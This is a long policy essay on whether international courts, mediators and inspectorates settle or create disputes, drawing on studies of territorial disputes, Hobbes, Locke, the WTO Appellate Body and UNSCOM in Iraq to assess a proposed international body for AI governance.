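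The content of the law matters as well as the presence of an institution. In *Does International Law Promote the Peaceful Settlement of International Disputes?*, Huth, Croco and Appel (2011) studied territorial disputes from 1945 to 2000, including 82 separate disputes after 1960. They expected the law to provide a focal point only if it was unambiguous and clearly favoured one side. Whether it did so should then affect when states chose talks over force, when they reached a final settlement, and when they preferred a court to bilateral talks. The data strongly supported these expectations.

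Clear law also influenced settlements negotiated out of court. *Bringing Law to the Table* (Huth, Croco and Appel, 2013), a follow-up study of every negotiated territorial settlement in the same period, found that states with a strong legal advantage were more likely to get favourable terms. A court's caseload may therefore understate its influence, because two states that both know how a judge would rule can settle without going to court.

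However, law can also make disputes worse. *Law and the Use of Force in World Politics* (Huth, Croco and Appel, 2012) found that legal clarity helped keep disputes peaceful before any violence but could raise the risk of escalation once fighting had begun. Unclear law may also create new disputes. After the Second World War, treaty conferences and court decisions produced competing rules for drawing maritime boundaries. *The law behind dispute onset* (Yüksel, 2024) found that new maritime disputes were more likely when legal uncertainty was high, and argues that this uncertainty allowed states to make excessive claims.

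Governments rarely go to court early in a dispute. McDowell (2018) studied territorial disputes from 1945 to 2012 and found that states try litigation only after repeated failures to settle have convinced them that they are stuck, though they do so sooner when the legal arguments are clear. His dissertation, *Dynamics of Settlement Failure and Litigation in Interstate Territorial Disputes*, extends the data to 2015 and finds that states which have won in court before are much quicker to propose litigation again.

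States can also reach lasting settlements without a judge. *Claims, treaties, and resolution of territorial disputes*, a Stanford FSI study of 141 pairs of states by Kenneth Schultz and Jennifer Jones, reports that treaties resolving a territorial conflict were associated with a large drop in the probability of later conflict. Part of that drop may reflect which states sign, since two governments that are ready for peace are more likely both to sign a treaty and to stay peaceful.

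### Mediated agreements may wear out

Because mediators cannot bind anyone, they have to persuade, press or pay the parties. That can produce an agreement sooner than a stable peace. Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without peace?*, tested this on international crises from 1918 to 2001. Mediation helped the parties find terms they could both accept. But a mediator's threats and rewards are temporary. Once the mediator loses influence and the parties' demands change, the parties may be left with a deal that neither would have made alone. Pospieszna and Schneider (2011) summarise his results as showing that mediation lowered the risk of renewed conflict in the first few years, but that mediated peace was more likely to break down in the long run. They also cite an earlier study by Suzanne Werner, which found that mediation had no effect on how long peace lasted after a war.

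The style of mediation also affects the outcome. *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues, 2006) compared three styles in crises over the same period: only helping the parties communicate, proposing terms, and using threats and rewards. Threats and rewards did most to produce a formal agreement, while help with communication did most to reduce tension afterwards.

Later work has softened the claim about the long run. The risk that a settlement collapses in a given year can give a different impression from the share of settlements still standing after several years. Suppose 10% of surviving unmediated settlements collapse every year, while 2% of surviving mediated settlements collapse in each of the first three years and 12% in each year after that. From the fourth year on, a mediated settlement is more likely to collapse in any given year. Yet after ten years,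 about 38 of every 100 mediated settlements still stand, compared with 35 of every 100 unmediated ones.

Constantin Ruhe and Iris Volg reanalysed mediation by threats and rewards in terms of how long peace survives. Beardsley (2021) replied in *Clarifying the mediation dilemma*. He agreed that their method shows the trade-offs more clearly, and accepted their finding that gentler mediation does less to stabilise peace than his original analysis had suggested.

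Some mediators can enforce commitments, and this seems to help at the start. In *Committing to Bargain*, Danneman studied civil wars between 1945 and 1999 in which other states mediated. The warring sides were more likely to enter talks and strike bargains when the mediator was able and willing to hold them to their commitment to bargain. But the thesis *Conflict and Third Party Mediation* finds no consensus among researchers on whether, how or why such enforcement works. An AI body without enforcement powers would in any case have to rely on the gentler methods.

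### Do states only promise what is easy?

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised the main difficulty with all such evidence in "Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?" (1996). Other scholars had observed that states keep most of their treaties and concluded that enforcement was unimportant. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that states might keep them because the treaties require so little. They measured an agreement's "depth" by how far it moves states from what they would have done anyway. States can gain more by cheating on a deeper agreement, so it needs stronger enforcement.

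If ten governments signed a treaty requiring AI developers to test each new model for at least one week, when every developer already tests for two, compliance would be 100% but nothing would change. If the treaty instead required six months of testing and half the developers complied, its compliance record would look much worse, but it would have achieved far more.

Members of the International Monetary Fund can promise, under Article VIII of its charter, not to restrict certain international payments. Beth Simmons reported in 2000 that governments that made this promise mostly kept it. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that the Fund had encouraged governments to sign once their policies were already in order, so their compliance was partly due to which states signed. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared signatories with similar non-signatories and still found that signing had an effect.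 Differences between the states that sign and those that don't can therefore make a treaty look more effective than it is, without explaining all of its apparent success.

Selection can also make a third party look worse than it is. If states go to court only when talks have failed, as McDowell found, judges get the stubborn cases. But states also withhold consent in the cases they care about most, which keeps those cases from judges. The first effect tends to lower compliance rates and the second to raise them, so a raw rate is hard to interpret. The studies of territorial disputes at least look at conflicts over something states want badly, so easy promises are a less likely explanation for compliance there, though states may still have chosen the easier disputes to submit.

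### Should the judges depend on the parties?

If a court's power depends on states being willing to use and obey it, its judges might do well to keep those states happy. Tumonis (2014) describes a widespread belief among legal scholars that courts could become as central to disputes between states as they are to disputes within a country. In "Judicial Independence in International Tribunals" (2005), Eric Posner and John Yoo argued against a related belief that international courts work better the more independent they are.

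Posner and Yoo distinguished dependent tribunals from independent ones. Two states set up a dependent tribunal for one dispute and choose the arbitrators themselves. An arbitrator who strays far from what both sides can accept will not get more work. Judges on an independent court have fixed terms and may hear cases that one side would rather avoid, so they can follow their own ideals or the interests of other states. Posner and Yoo expected governments to use independent courts less and disobey them more. They compared tribunals by compliance, use and the success of the treaties they served, and concluded that independence did not bring success. They treated the EU's court as an exception because the EU's member states were already politically integrated.

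Laurence Helfer and Anne-Marie Slaughter answered Posner and Yoo in "Why States Create International Tribunals" (2005). They disputed how the two had selected and scored the tribunals, and asked why states kept founding independent courts if those courts served them badly. They argued that independence makes states' promises believable. When dozens of countries sign a treaty, a breach can harm all of them, and arbitrators who answer only to the two disputants might approve a deal that harms the other members. States then limit the courts' independence, for example by controlling appointments, budgets and the wording of treaties, which Helfer and Slaughter called "constrained independence".

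Posner and Yoo's comparison also has a selection problem. Two governments that set up a tribunal for a single dispute already want it settled, so their good record of compliance is weak evidence of how the same arbitrators would do with an unwilling defendant. Still, Posner and Yoo's point about incentives is sound for a dispute that affects only two parties, each of which can walk away. Helfer and Slaughter have the better case where outsiders bear the harm. Arbitrators chosen by Washington and Beijing might be enough to settle a disagreement between them over the terms of a mutual inspection. But if both governments agreed to excuse a dangerous release, Australia or Kenya would want a judge whom neither Washington nor Beijing had picked.

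### What would carry over to AI

Ferejohn and colleagues observe that international tribunals have had most of their success with low-stakes problems in which the parties need to coordinate. AI has many of these. Developers and governments need to agree on a deadline for reporting incidents, a format for test results and a definition of a serious incident. Most would gain more from having one answer than from getting the answer they prefer, so a ruling could work as it does for the two fishing fleets.

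An order to stop training an AI model is much harder to sustain. A government that believes the leader in AI will dominate its rivals is unlikely to give up the lead to protect its reputation. But high stakes can also favour settlement. The arbitrator in the theoretical model succeeds because fighting is damaging, and if both rivals expect an uncontrolled race to end in disaster, they may each prefer a mediocre ruling to none.

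The arbitrator in the model can also see how strong each side is. A judge in a boundary case can see nearly as much, because both states can usually produce the maps and treaties. In a dispute about an AI model, most of the evidence is on the developer's own servers, where outsiders cannot easily check it. There is also little law to apply. The findings of Huth and colleagues apply to disputes in which legal principles clearly favour one side, but no treaty yet states how dangerous an AI model may be before a company must stop. If governments adopted several competing standards, AI disputes could come to resemble the maritime boundary disputes that Yüksel studied.

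A third party's ruling might give political cover to a leader who privately wants to slow her country's AI companies but fears being accused of surrendering to a rival. She could say that an impartial body had required both countries to slow down. This works only if her voters respect the body. In the United States, whose government rejects global governance of AI, obeying such a ruling might hurt a president politically more than making the same concession directly.

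Timing may be the most serious difference. Cases at the ICJ commonly take years, and a disputed border is still there when the court rules. An AI developer can train and release several new models in that time. A late ruling could still award compensation or settle the rule for future cases, but it could not recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, or take back a lead that a rival has used to build something stronger. The ICJ can issue interim orders within weeks. An AI tribunal would need a similar power, but it would have to use it on incomplete evidence and would make more mistakes.

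Mediators can move faster, and a few years of calm might be very valuable while researchers work on safety. But Beardsley attributes the later breakdown of mediated agreements partly to changes in the parties' demands. Between AI rivals, those demands could change within months, as soon as one side concluded from its new model that it no longer needed the deal.

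## Do third parties create new disputes? The argument and the replies

Opponents of an international body for AI can argue that it would create new disputes about the body itself, and that far more would be at stake than in an ordinary disagreement. Suppose two neighbours who disagree about a fence hire a surveyor to find the boundary, and she decides for one of them. The other replies that she measured badly, that she plays tennis with the winner, and that they had only asked her about the back garden. The neighbours may now have three more disputes, all about the surveyor.

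### The argument in steps

1. Every third party has interests of its own and can make mistakes.
2. Somebody has to interpret its powers, because no founding document covers every case.
3. The parties can therefore disagree with it about its neutrality, its findings and its powers. They could not have had these disagreements before it existed.
4. If another body judges such a disagreement, steps 1 to 3 apply to that body too.
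5. If the third party judges the disagreement itself, it is a judge in its own case.
6. If nobody judges it, the parties have a dispute without a judge, which is what they wanted to escape.
7. So bringing in a third party adds disputes, and adding more judges cannot remove them all.

The argument applies even if the third party is not corrupt, because Kavka's point that sincere people disagree about facts and rights also holds for sincere inspectors.

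Suppose an AI agency reports that a developer trained a larger model than a treaty allows. The developer's government could answer that the inspectors misread the logs, that most of the inspectors come from rival countries, or that the model is military and the treaty covers only civilian ones.

The conclusion can mean any of three things:

- A third party causes some disputes that would not exist without it.
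- It causes more disputes than it settles.
- Disputes about it never end, because every judge needs a further judge. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a regress argument.

Steps 1 to 3 make a good case that some new disputes will arise. Wagner (2024) supports this in *Private law and public law within a theory of society*, which describes political offices as creating conflicts as well as resolving them. But a surveyor who ends a hundred quarrels and starts two has also caused new disputes, and few people would want to stop her. The argument gives no figures to show whether a body would cause more disputes than it settles. Whether the disputes ever end depends on steps 4 to 6, which have a much longer history.

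### Hobbes and the endless series of sovereigns

Thomas Hobbes stated the regress in *Leviathan* (1651). In chapter 29, on what weakens or dissolves a state, he rejects the idea that the sovereign, the person or assembly with supreme power, must obey the state's own laws. He argues that this would require a judge above the sovereign with the power to punish him. That judge would then be a new sovereign, and by the same reasoning someone would need the power to punish the judge, "and so continually without end".

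Hobbes thought an endless series of judges, each set over the last, was absurd, and he wanted to prevent it by having one sovereign whom nobody could judge. He was not arguing against judges in general. His regress also concerns supreme power, which an AI agency that can only publish reports does not have. Its members do not need a second agency to punish it, because they can ignore it, cut its budget or leave.

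Hobbes's attack on divided power is more awkward for such an agency. He wrote that if a king and a church both claim to declare the law, every subject has two masters who each expect obedience. An AI company could be in this position if an international agency ordered it to hand over a model's records and its own government forbade it on security grounds. Without the agency, the company would have only its government's order to obey.

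Hobbes also warned rulers against giving up a power in the hope of taking it back later, because foreigners will hold them to the promise for reasons of their own. William the Conqueror swore to respect the liberty of the Church, and a century later the Pope supported Archbishop Thomas Becket against Henry II. Similarly, a government that accepts AI inspectors gives its rivals a new complaint to make against it, and those rivals might back the inspectors mainly to slow it down.

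### Locke on judges in their own case

John Locke feared the kind of judge Hobbes wanted, a sovereign whom no one else could judge. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), Locke agreed that people are biased when they judge their own disputes, and that government is the proper remedy for this in the state of nature, where people have no common government. But he added in section 13 that absolute monarchs "are but men". A king who decides his own quarrels with his subjects is as biased as anyone else, and he has an army to enforce his decisions.

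In sections 90 to 93, Locke concludes that a king and his subjects remain in the state of nature with each other because they have no common judge. He adds that the subjects are worse off than before, because they have lost the right to defend themselves. He compares people who accept such a king for protection from one another to people who guard against polecats and foxes but think it safe to be "devoured by lions".

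Locke's solution was to put judges under published, standing laws and to make the legislature a trustee for the people. This still left no judge for a dispute between the people and the legislature. If the people believe the legislature has betrayed them, they can only make what he called an "appeal to heaven", meaning that they may resist by force. He therefore accepted step 6 of the argument but still thought a judge bound by law was better than none.

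His complaint is stronger when the judge has more power. An absolute king can take a subject's house and hang him if he objects, whereas an outvoted member of WAICO can leave. An agency that controlled the world's supply of advanced chips would have power closer to the king's.

### Anarchy inside the government

The political scientist Alfred Cuzán argued in *Do We Ever Really Get Out of Anarchy?* (1979) that people never escape anarchy. If a baker and a miller quarrel over a late delivery, a government court settles the dispute as a third party. But if the president, the legislature and the highest court quarrel with each other, there is no third party outside the government to settle the dispute and make them obey. Cuzán called this political anarchy, to distinguish it from the natural anarchy of a society without a government.

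Cuzán (2010), in *Revisiting "Do We Ever Really Get Out of Anarchy?"*, gives an example from Massachusetts. In 2003 the state's highest court ruled that same-sex couples had a right to marry. Opponents collected enough signatures to propose an amendment to the state constitution, and the constitution required the legislature to vote on it. The legislature recessed twice without voting. In December 2006 the court ruled that the legislators had a duty to vote but that it had no remedy if they refused.

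The parties managed without a further judge, although the regress argument implies that they now needed one. The legislature voted on 2 January 2007 and gave the amendment 61 votes, more than the 50 it needed to go forward. The amendment fell five votes short in a second vote that June. Cuzán thinks the court's words may have made the difference, although the court could not enforce them.

A dispute without a judge can end peacefully. Locke allowed for this by distinguishing the state of nature from the state of war. People with no common judge are in the state of nature, but they are at war only if someone uses force or clearly intends to.

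Cuzán also considers some kinds of anarchy better than others. He counts constitutional democracy, dictatorship and civil war all as anarchy, but he argued in his original essay, reprinted in 2007, that political systems with dispersed power are much less violent than hierarchical ones. His thesis is therefore less alarming than its title, since we can infer very little about how well people can live from the fact that they cannot escape anarchy, if the term covers both a peaceful democracy and a civil war.

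### Hoppe's self-serving judge

The economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe, who wants to abolish the state, puts more weight on the judge's motives. In *Hoppe Lecture at Modelhof Academy* (2026), the transcript of a talk he gave in 2012, he defines the state as the organisation that makes the final decision in every conflict, including those it is involved in. When a citizen accuses a policeman, another employee of the same organisation decides who is right. Hoppe predicts that such an organisation will provoke conflicts and then settle them in its own favour. He thinks constitutional courts don't prevent this, because their judges belong to the state and are paid from taxes.

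Hoppe says this follows from how a state is built, but it is a prediction about behaviour, and some cases contradict it. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), which Cuzán discusses, the US Supreme Court struck down a provision Congress had passed to stop foreign detainees at Guantánamo from challenging their detention in American courts. Judges may care more about their reputation, or their court's power, than about pleasing the rest of the government. The case shows that being paid from the same taxes as the rest of the government is not enough to make judges rule for the state, though one case does not prove that state judges are usually fair to citizens.

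Hoppe also objects to the state in particular, not to third parties in general. He wants competing private firms to provide arbitration, and he condemns the state because it forbids such competition and taxes people without a contract. An AI body that governments join and fund by choice would do neither. A milder form of his worry would still apply, because an inspectorate's staff want their work to matter. They may read its powers broadly and find reasons to inspect more often, which would create more chances for disputes.

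### Giving somebody the last word

The regress continues only if every dispute needs a judge, so the simplest reply is to agree in advance that the judge's decisions are final. A chess club can do this with its arbiter. The players know she will sometimes be wrong, but they would rather lose an occasional game unfairly than argue all evening and never finish the tournament.

International law already uses this method. Under the ICJ's Statute, if two states disagree about whether the court has jurisdiction, the court decides. The court is then a judge in its own case, as step 5 says, but the states knew that when they accepted the Statute.

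A convention of treating decisions as final lasts as long as the parties lose more by reopening decisions than by accepting wrong ones. A chess player who accepts a wrong decision risks one game, but a government that has to stop training its best model may believe it is risking its security, and may decide that the convention was never meant for such a case. The parties also have to agree on whose decision is final. If a body in Geneva and another in Shanghai reached opposite findings about the same model, each bloc could call its own body's decision final.

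Making an arbiter's decisions final does not make her fair, so it does little to answer Locke or Hoppe. Members can reduce the danger of bias by giving her the last word only on narrow questions, such as whether a test followed the agreed method.

Even if every decision can be appealed, the number of disputes can remain finite. Suppose each decision causes *r* new disputes on average, and another judge decides each of them. One original dispute then leads to an average of *r* disputes about the first judge's decision, *r*² about the next round of decisions, and so on. If *r* is less than 1, the expected total, including the original, is 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, or 1/(1 − *r*). If *r* is 0.3, a hundred original disputes lead to about 43 more, very few of which reach a fourth judge.

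If *r* is 1 or more, the expected total number of disputes has no limit. Whether the disputes go on for ever therefore depends on how often losers contest decisions. Hobbes's reasoning shows that somebody could always demand another judge, but not that somebody always will. Time, money and boredom usually keep *r* down, though they may have less effect on two rich governments that both gain from delay.

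### Checks that run in a circle

Overseers can be arranged in a circle, so that each answers to another and none is at the top. This avoids needing either a final judge or an endless chain of them. In a tennis club, for example, the members elect a committee, the committee hires an auditor, and the auditor reports on the committee to the members. An AI body could have inspectors who report breaches, a panel that reviews their findings, and a council of governments that appoints the panel and has to publish its reasons for rejecting a finding.

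Hobbes had seen a king and a parliament fight a civil war, and he wrote that "powers divided mutually destroy each other". Institutions that check one another can work, but they are not guaranteed to. The American president, Congress and Supreme Court have checked one another since 1789, though the country also had a civil war.

Cuzán argues that a government with divided power works only if the people in it practise restraint. Winners have to leave losers a share of power, and losers have to accept defeat for the time being. He cites the historian S. E. Finer's comparison of Venice and Florence, two medieval republics that both divided power. Florence had frequent revolutions and purges, while Venice stayed stable with little use of force. Finer thought Venice's constitution was better designed in a few respects, but gave most of the credit to its aristocrats, who put the republic above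 their own rivalries.

Two cities are weak evidence, but they suggest a problem for AI. The United States and China could copy a set of checks from an existing organisation in a few weeks, but habits of restraint take much longer to develop. Without those habits, each office can use its powers to block the others. A deadlock between the inspectors and the review panel would suit a developer that wanted to keep training. A circle of checks also fails if one government controls several of the offices, because those offices then don't really check each other.

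Cuzán guesses that leaders can help create restraint by example, as George Washington did when he declined to seek a third term. If so, a new AI body might begin with low-stakes disputes, so that its members get some practice at losing before they have to accept a decision about their most valuable models.

### Law without a central enforcer

Part of the regress is about force. If a judge needs police to carry out her decisions, somebody has to restrain the police, and so on. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) presents a model in which there are no police.

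A seller deals repeatedly with two buyers, A and B. He can cut costs in ways that may harm one of them, and the buyers have different private ideas of what counts as a breach. A late delivery might ruin a buyer who keeps no stock but hardly matter to another. The only punishment is a boycott, which deters the seller only if both buyers join in. Suppose he gains 4 by cheating and loses 3 for each buyer who boycotts him. He still comes out 1 ahead if one buyer boycotts him, but ends up 2 behind if both do.

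The buyers need to know when to act together, so an institution such as a merchant guild or a group of village elders publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or acceptable. The institution cannot punish anybody. When it announces that the seller has wronged B, A has to decide whether to join a boycott. She would lose something by joining, and she does not care about B.

She joins to keep the system going. If she stays out, B and the seller conclude that there will be no more joint boycotts, and the seller is then free to cheat her too. Suppose she loses 2 by boycotting now and gains 1 in every later round from being protected against cheating. If *w* is again the weight she gives to the next round, the later gains are worth *w*/(1 − *w*) in total, which makes up for the loss once *w* reaches two thirds.

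This works only if she expects the elders to protect her in future. Hadfield and Weingast show that the elders' rules therefore have to be general, stable and impersonal, and that the elders have to listen to new kinds of complaint. If the elders help only their friends, everyone else has no reason to join in.

The model shows a gap between steps 3 and 4. A party can disagree with a third party without starting a dispute that needs another judge. For example, A may privately think the elders got B's case wrong and still join the boycott, because she gains more from having a shared rule than from getting her way this time.

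The International Center for Law & Economics calls the model an existence proof. It shows that such an order is possible in principle but does not predict when one will arise. In a later paper, Hadfield and Weingast criticise theories of the rule of law that assume a governing body able to punish people, since this skips the hardest part of building law where no such body exists. The criticism also applies to any plan that begins by giving an AI agency enforcement powers, because rival governments would first have to agree to create them.

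Boycotts would be harder to organise against a frontier developer than against the seller in the model. Governments that joined one would cut their own companies off from some of the best AI systems, and the developer's home government might retaliate. The model also requires every buyer to take part, and a single refusal destroys the others' confidence. That condition is reasonable with two buyers, but among dozens of governments at least one would probably refuse, so a workable boycott would have to succeed even if some governments stayed out.

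### When the new disputes are cheaper

A third party may be worth having even if it causes more disputes than it settles, provided the new ones do less damage. For example, most neighbours would rather argue about a surveyor's method than physically fight over a fence.

As an invented example, suppose a group of countries has ten disputes a year, each doing them 10 units of harm. They set up a body that settles six of these disputes, which avoids 60 units of harm, but it also causes eight new disputes about its own conduct. If each new dispute does 3 units of harm, the total is 24, and the countries are 36 units better off. If each does 10, like the old ones, the total is 80, and the countries are 20 units worse off.

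| | No body | Body, new disputes cost 3 each | Body, new disputes cost 10 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old disputes left | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| New disputes | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| All disputes | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Total cost | 100 | 64 | 120 |

The countries should want the body only if a new dispute costs less than 7.5 on average, which is the 60 they save divided by the eight new disputes. This test holds even though the total number of disputes rises from ten to twelve in both cases with a body, and an opponent could truthfully say that it causes more disputes than it settles. The body's running costs also count, and if it needed a yearly budget of more than 36, the countries would lose money even with the cheap disputes.

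Even if the new disputes never ended, they could in principle cost less than the disputes they replaced. In this example the body causes eight new disputes by settling six, or 4/3 per decision. Suppose that further judges decide the new disputes and cause more at the same rate, that their decisions save nothing, and that each dispute costs only 30% as much as the one that led to it. The number of disputes then grows in every round, but each round costs 40% as much as the one before. The rounds cost 24, 9.6, 3.84 and so on, for a total of 40, which is less than the 60 saved. Real costs would not keep shrinking like this, because even a trivial case takes some time to decide.

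An average can also leave out a rare disaster. Suppose that each year the body's work has a 4% chance of causing a complete break between two major powers, and that such a break would be a loss of 1,000. The expected loss is 40 a year, which would turn the gain of 36 into a net loss of 4.

Disputes over AI could be minor or serious. If two governments each suspect the other of secretly training a dangerous model, they may speed up their own work or sabotage each other's. An argument about whether an inspector used the right test is much less dangerous and may take up only some experts' time. But if a government accuses the inspector of stealing a model for a rival, it might expel her and leave the treaty. Wrongly clearing a country could be worse, because other countries would trust the finding and become less vigilant. Which kind of dispute is typical cannot be determined by reasoning alone,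 so the best available evidence is the record of earlier courts and inspectorates.

### Why counting relationships proves nothing

Opponents and supporters of a common body could each argue their case by counting the relationships in which a dispute could arise. Among *n* parties there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten parties have 45 relationships. A common body adds one with each party, for a total of 55, and opponents could argue that more relationships mean more disputes. Supporters could argue that if the parties deal with each other through the body, its ten relationships with them replace the original 45.

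Both arguments treat every relationship as equally likely to cause disputes. If the invented example has ten countries, they form 45 pairs, and the ten original disputes a year come to about 0.22 per pair. After the body is set up, the pairs have four disputes a year, or about 0.09 each, while the ten links between the countries and the body have eight, or 0.8 each. A link to the body then causes about nine times as many disputes as a link between two countries. If the body caused one dispute a year instead of eight, there would still be 55 relationships, but a link to the body would cause about as many disputes as a link between two countries, and the total would fall from the original ten disputes a year to five.

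The count also depends on which parties it includes. WAICO's 38 signatories form 703 pairs but have only 38 links to the organisation, so a common body looks efficient. A body between the United States and China would seem needlessly complicated, because it would add two links to a single pair. Each count fits part of the problem, since people use frontier AI in almost every country but most of its developers work in two.

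A new body also changes existing relationships. Two members that had never quarrelled may quarrel over which of them provides its director. Two others may stop arguing about how soon to report an incident, because the treaty sets a deadline.

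## What happened when international courts and inspectors became part of the dispute?

Disputes about a third party come in five types. A party can say that the third party had no right to take up the question (jurisdiction), favours the other side (bias) or got the facts wrong (evidence). It can also say that the third party, though entitled to take up the question, did more than it was asked to do (overreach), as when a surveyor hired to find a boundary also orders a neighbour to repaint his fence. Or it can ignore the decision (refusal to comply).

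Governments have quarrelled with third parties in all five ways. Four well-known cases involve two courts, which ruled on world trade and the South China Sea, and two inspectorates, which worked in Iraq and Iran.

### The trade court without judges

Before 1995, governments took their trade disputes to panels under an agreement called the GATT, and any country, including the loser, could block a ruling. The World Trade Organization (WTO) removed that veto. Under its rules, a panel's ruling would take effect unless every member, including the winner, objected (Hart and Murrill, 2021, *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body*). The loser could appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal of seven members. If the loser ignored the final ruling, the WTO could authorise the winner to retaliate, for example by raising duties on the loser's goods.

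The United States helped design this system but came to think that the judges were taking more power than members had given them. In *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020), the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) complained that the judges missed their 90-day deadline, re-examined facts when they were supposed to review only law, answered questions the dispute did not raise, and told panels to treat earlier rulings as binding. It objected to "a rule imposed by three individuals sitting in Geneva", referring to the three judges who heard each appeal.

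One of the quarrels was about zeroing, a way of calculating how much a foreign firm is dumping, or selling exports below its normal price. Suppose a firm charges 100 at home and makes two export sales, at 90 and 110. Its average export price is 100, so on average it is not dumping. An official who uses zeroing ignores the extra 10 on the second sale, so the average comes to 95 and the firm has to pay a duty. The Appellate Body held that the treaty forbade this. USTR replied that the text contains no such ban and that the judges had invented it.

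The United States had a stronger case on deadlines than on interpretation. The Appellate Body did miss its deadline, and the United States objected to this in 2011 after a ruling on Chinese tyres that it had won, so the objection was not just a reaction to losing. The complaint about interpretation is harder to judge. Hart and Murrill note that the Appellate Body's defenders blamed vague treaty texts, and a court that has to apply a vague clause will add to its meaning whichever way it rules.

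There is little sign of bias against the United States. Kucik found in *Understanding the Crisis in Geneva* that the United States lost 89% of its disputes, compared with an average of 92% for all members. Those rates could hide some bias if the cases against the United States were unusually weak, but they seem more consistent with a court that was strict with everyone. Kucik also found that the Appellate Body followed its own precedents 77% of the time and extended them 10% of the time. That supports USTR's claim that the judges were building up case law, but not its view that they had no right to do so.

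The United States could not overturn the rulings, but it could veto the appointment of judges. The Obama administration blocked one reappointment in 2016, and the Trump administration blocked all appointments. On 11 December 2019 the Appellate Body fell below the three members it needed to hear an appeal. The Biden administration continued to block appointments. *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* (McLoone, 2026) reports that the United States stopped the selection of judges for the 100th time on 25 September 2026.

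A country that loses a World Trade Organization dispute can now appeal to a court that has no judges. The ruling then never takes effect, and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate. Trade lawyers call this an appeal into the void. Pahis (2024), in *Appeals after the Appellate Body*, counted 25 panel reports from 2020 to 2022. Governments appealed 18 of them into the void, and the accused country filed 17 of those appeals. New disputes fell to about seven a year, from an average of 24 over the previous 25 years, although Pahis thinks the blockade on appointing judges was probably only one of the reasons.

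Other governments have created a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Its members agree in advance that three arbitrators from a pool of ten will hear appeals in disputes among them. The rules address several of the American complaints by saying that arbitrators should finish within 90 days, not review the facts, and decide only what the dispute requires. By March 2026 the arrangement had 61 members and had resolved two appeals, according to a WTO release in EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. China, Japan, the EU and the United Kingdom have joined, but the United States and India have not.

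Agreeing to arbitrate appeals seems to change how losers behave. Pahis found that accused countries appealed in only two of the five disputes in which they had agreed to arbitrate, whereas governments that were free to appeal to the defunct Appellate Body did so in 18 of 22. Five disputes are too few to prove much. Howse writes in *Unappealable but not Unappealing* that panels have kept applying the Appellate Body's old rulings, the opposite of what its American critics wanted.

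The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, says it is a myth that the system does not function. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports that members have filed 55 new cases despite the paralysis. The EU told the other members in June 2026 that the WTO no longer guarantees a binding and independent decision (EEAS, *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026*). The two claims are compatible because countries still bring cases against each other, but a loser outside the MPIA can keep a ruling from taking effect.

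The judges' conduct may not be the only reason for the blockade. By 2021, American officials had complained about that conduct for more than 16 years, under presidents of both parties, which suggests that the complaints were sincere. But a government that wants to raise tariffs on its own authority also benefits when nobody can hear appeals. In July 2026 the United States imposed extra duties of up to 37.5% on Brazilian goods, and in November it blocked Brazil's first request for a panel. Exame's *EUA bloqueiam na OMC pedido do Brasil contra tarifas de até 37,5%* (2026) explains that Brazil can get its panel by asking again in December, but a victory may have little practical effect without an appeals court.

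The Appellate Body created new disputes. *Busier than ever* (2018) reports that governments appealed 68% of panel rulings on average and that follow-up disputes over compliance took up a growing share of the caseload. But if governments had never created the Appellate Body, they might well have kept the GATT's rules, under which the loser could block a ruling. Instead, for 24 years a loser could not block a ruling on its own. Since the Appellate Body collapsed, the many governments outside the MPIA have had almost the same power to block rulings as they had under the GATT.

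### Weapons inspectors in Iraq

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles, and said sanctions would stay until it did. The original dispute was over whether Iraq was obeying. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find out, while the IAEA dealt with nuclear weapons. Inspectors could enter any site without notice and destroy banned weapons. Few states would accept such powers voluntarily, and Iraq accepted them because it had been defeated.

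Iraq and the inspectors soon disagreed about evidence. Iraq said it had used, lost or destroyed thousands of chemical warheads but offered no proof, according to the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington. Such claims are hard to prove, but the inspectors had good reason not to take Iraq's word, because until 1995 it had denied making biological weapons.

Iraq also accused the inspectors of spying, and it was partly right. Gellman (1999) reported that American intelligence services had for three years placed agents and equipment in the UN teams to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without UNSCOM's knowledge. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* describes how technicians hid antennas in the equipment they installed and picked up messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. In a separate operation, UNSCOM knowingly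 accepted American help intercepting the radio traffic of Iraqi security services to find out what they were hiding.

American officials replied that UN resolutions had asked governments for intelligence help. They blamed Iraq for using the same institutions to guard its weapons and its rulers, so that anyone listening for information about the weapons would also hear about the rulers (Arms Control Association). UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, denied that his organisation had ever spied for anyone. He may have been sincere, since one of UNSCOM's members could have used it as cover even if UNSCOM itself was neutral. An AI inspectorate that borrowed its specialists from governments, as UNSCOM did, would be open to the same abuse.

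Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors in 1998, and UNSCOM withdrew its staff that December, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country. The main press reports of spying appeared in January and March 1999, so they did not drive the inspectors out. Iraq's earlier suspicions may have contributed to its refusal to cooperate, as may its wish to keep its secrets and its anger about the sanctions. The reports made it harder for the inspectors to return. Crossette (1999) wrote that they were reducing the inspection system's chances of survival, and in 2002 the new chief inspector, Hans Blix, argued that the spying had badly hurt the UN's credibility (Los Angeles Times, 2002).

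Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 under a new body, which employed them directly instead of borrowing them from governments. By March 2003 they had found no stockpiles of banned weapons, though Blix said that questions remained and asked for a few more months. The IAEA reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States, Britain and their allies invaded later that month, even though the inspectors' findings gave governments reasons to wait.

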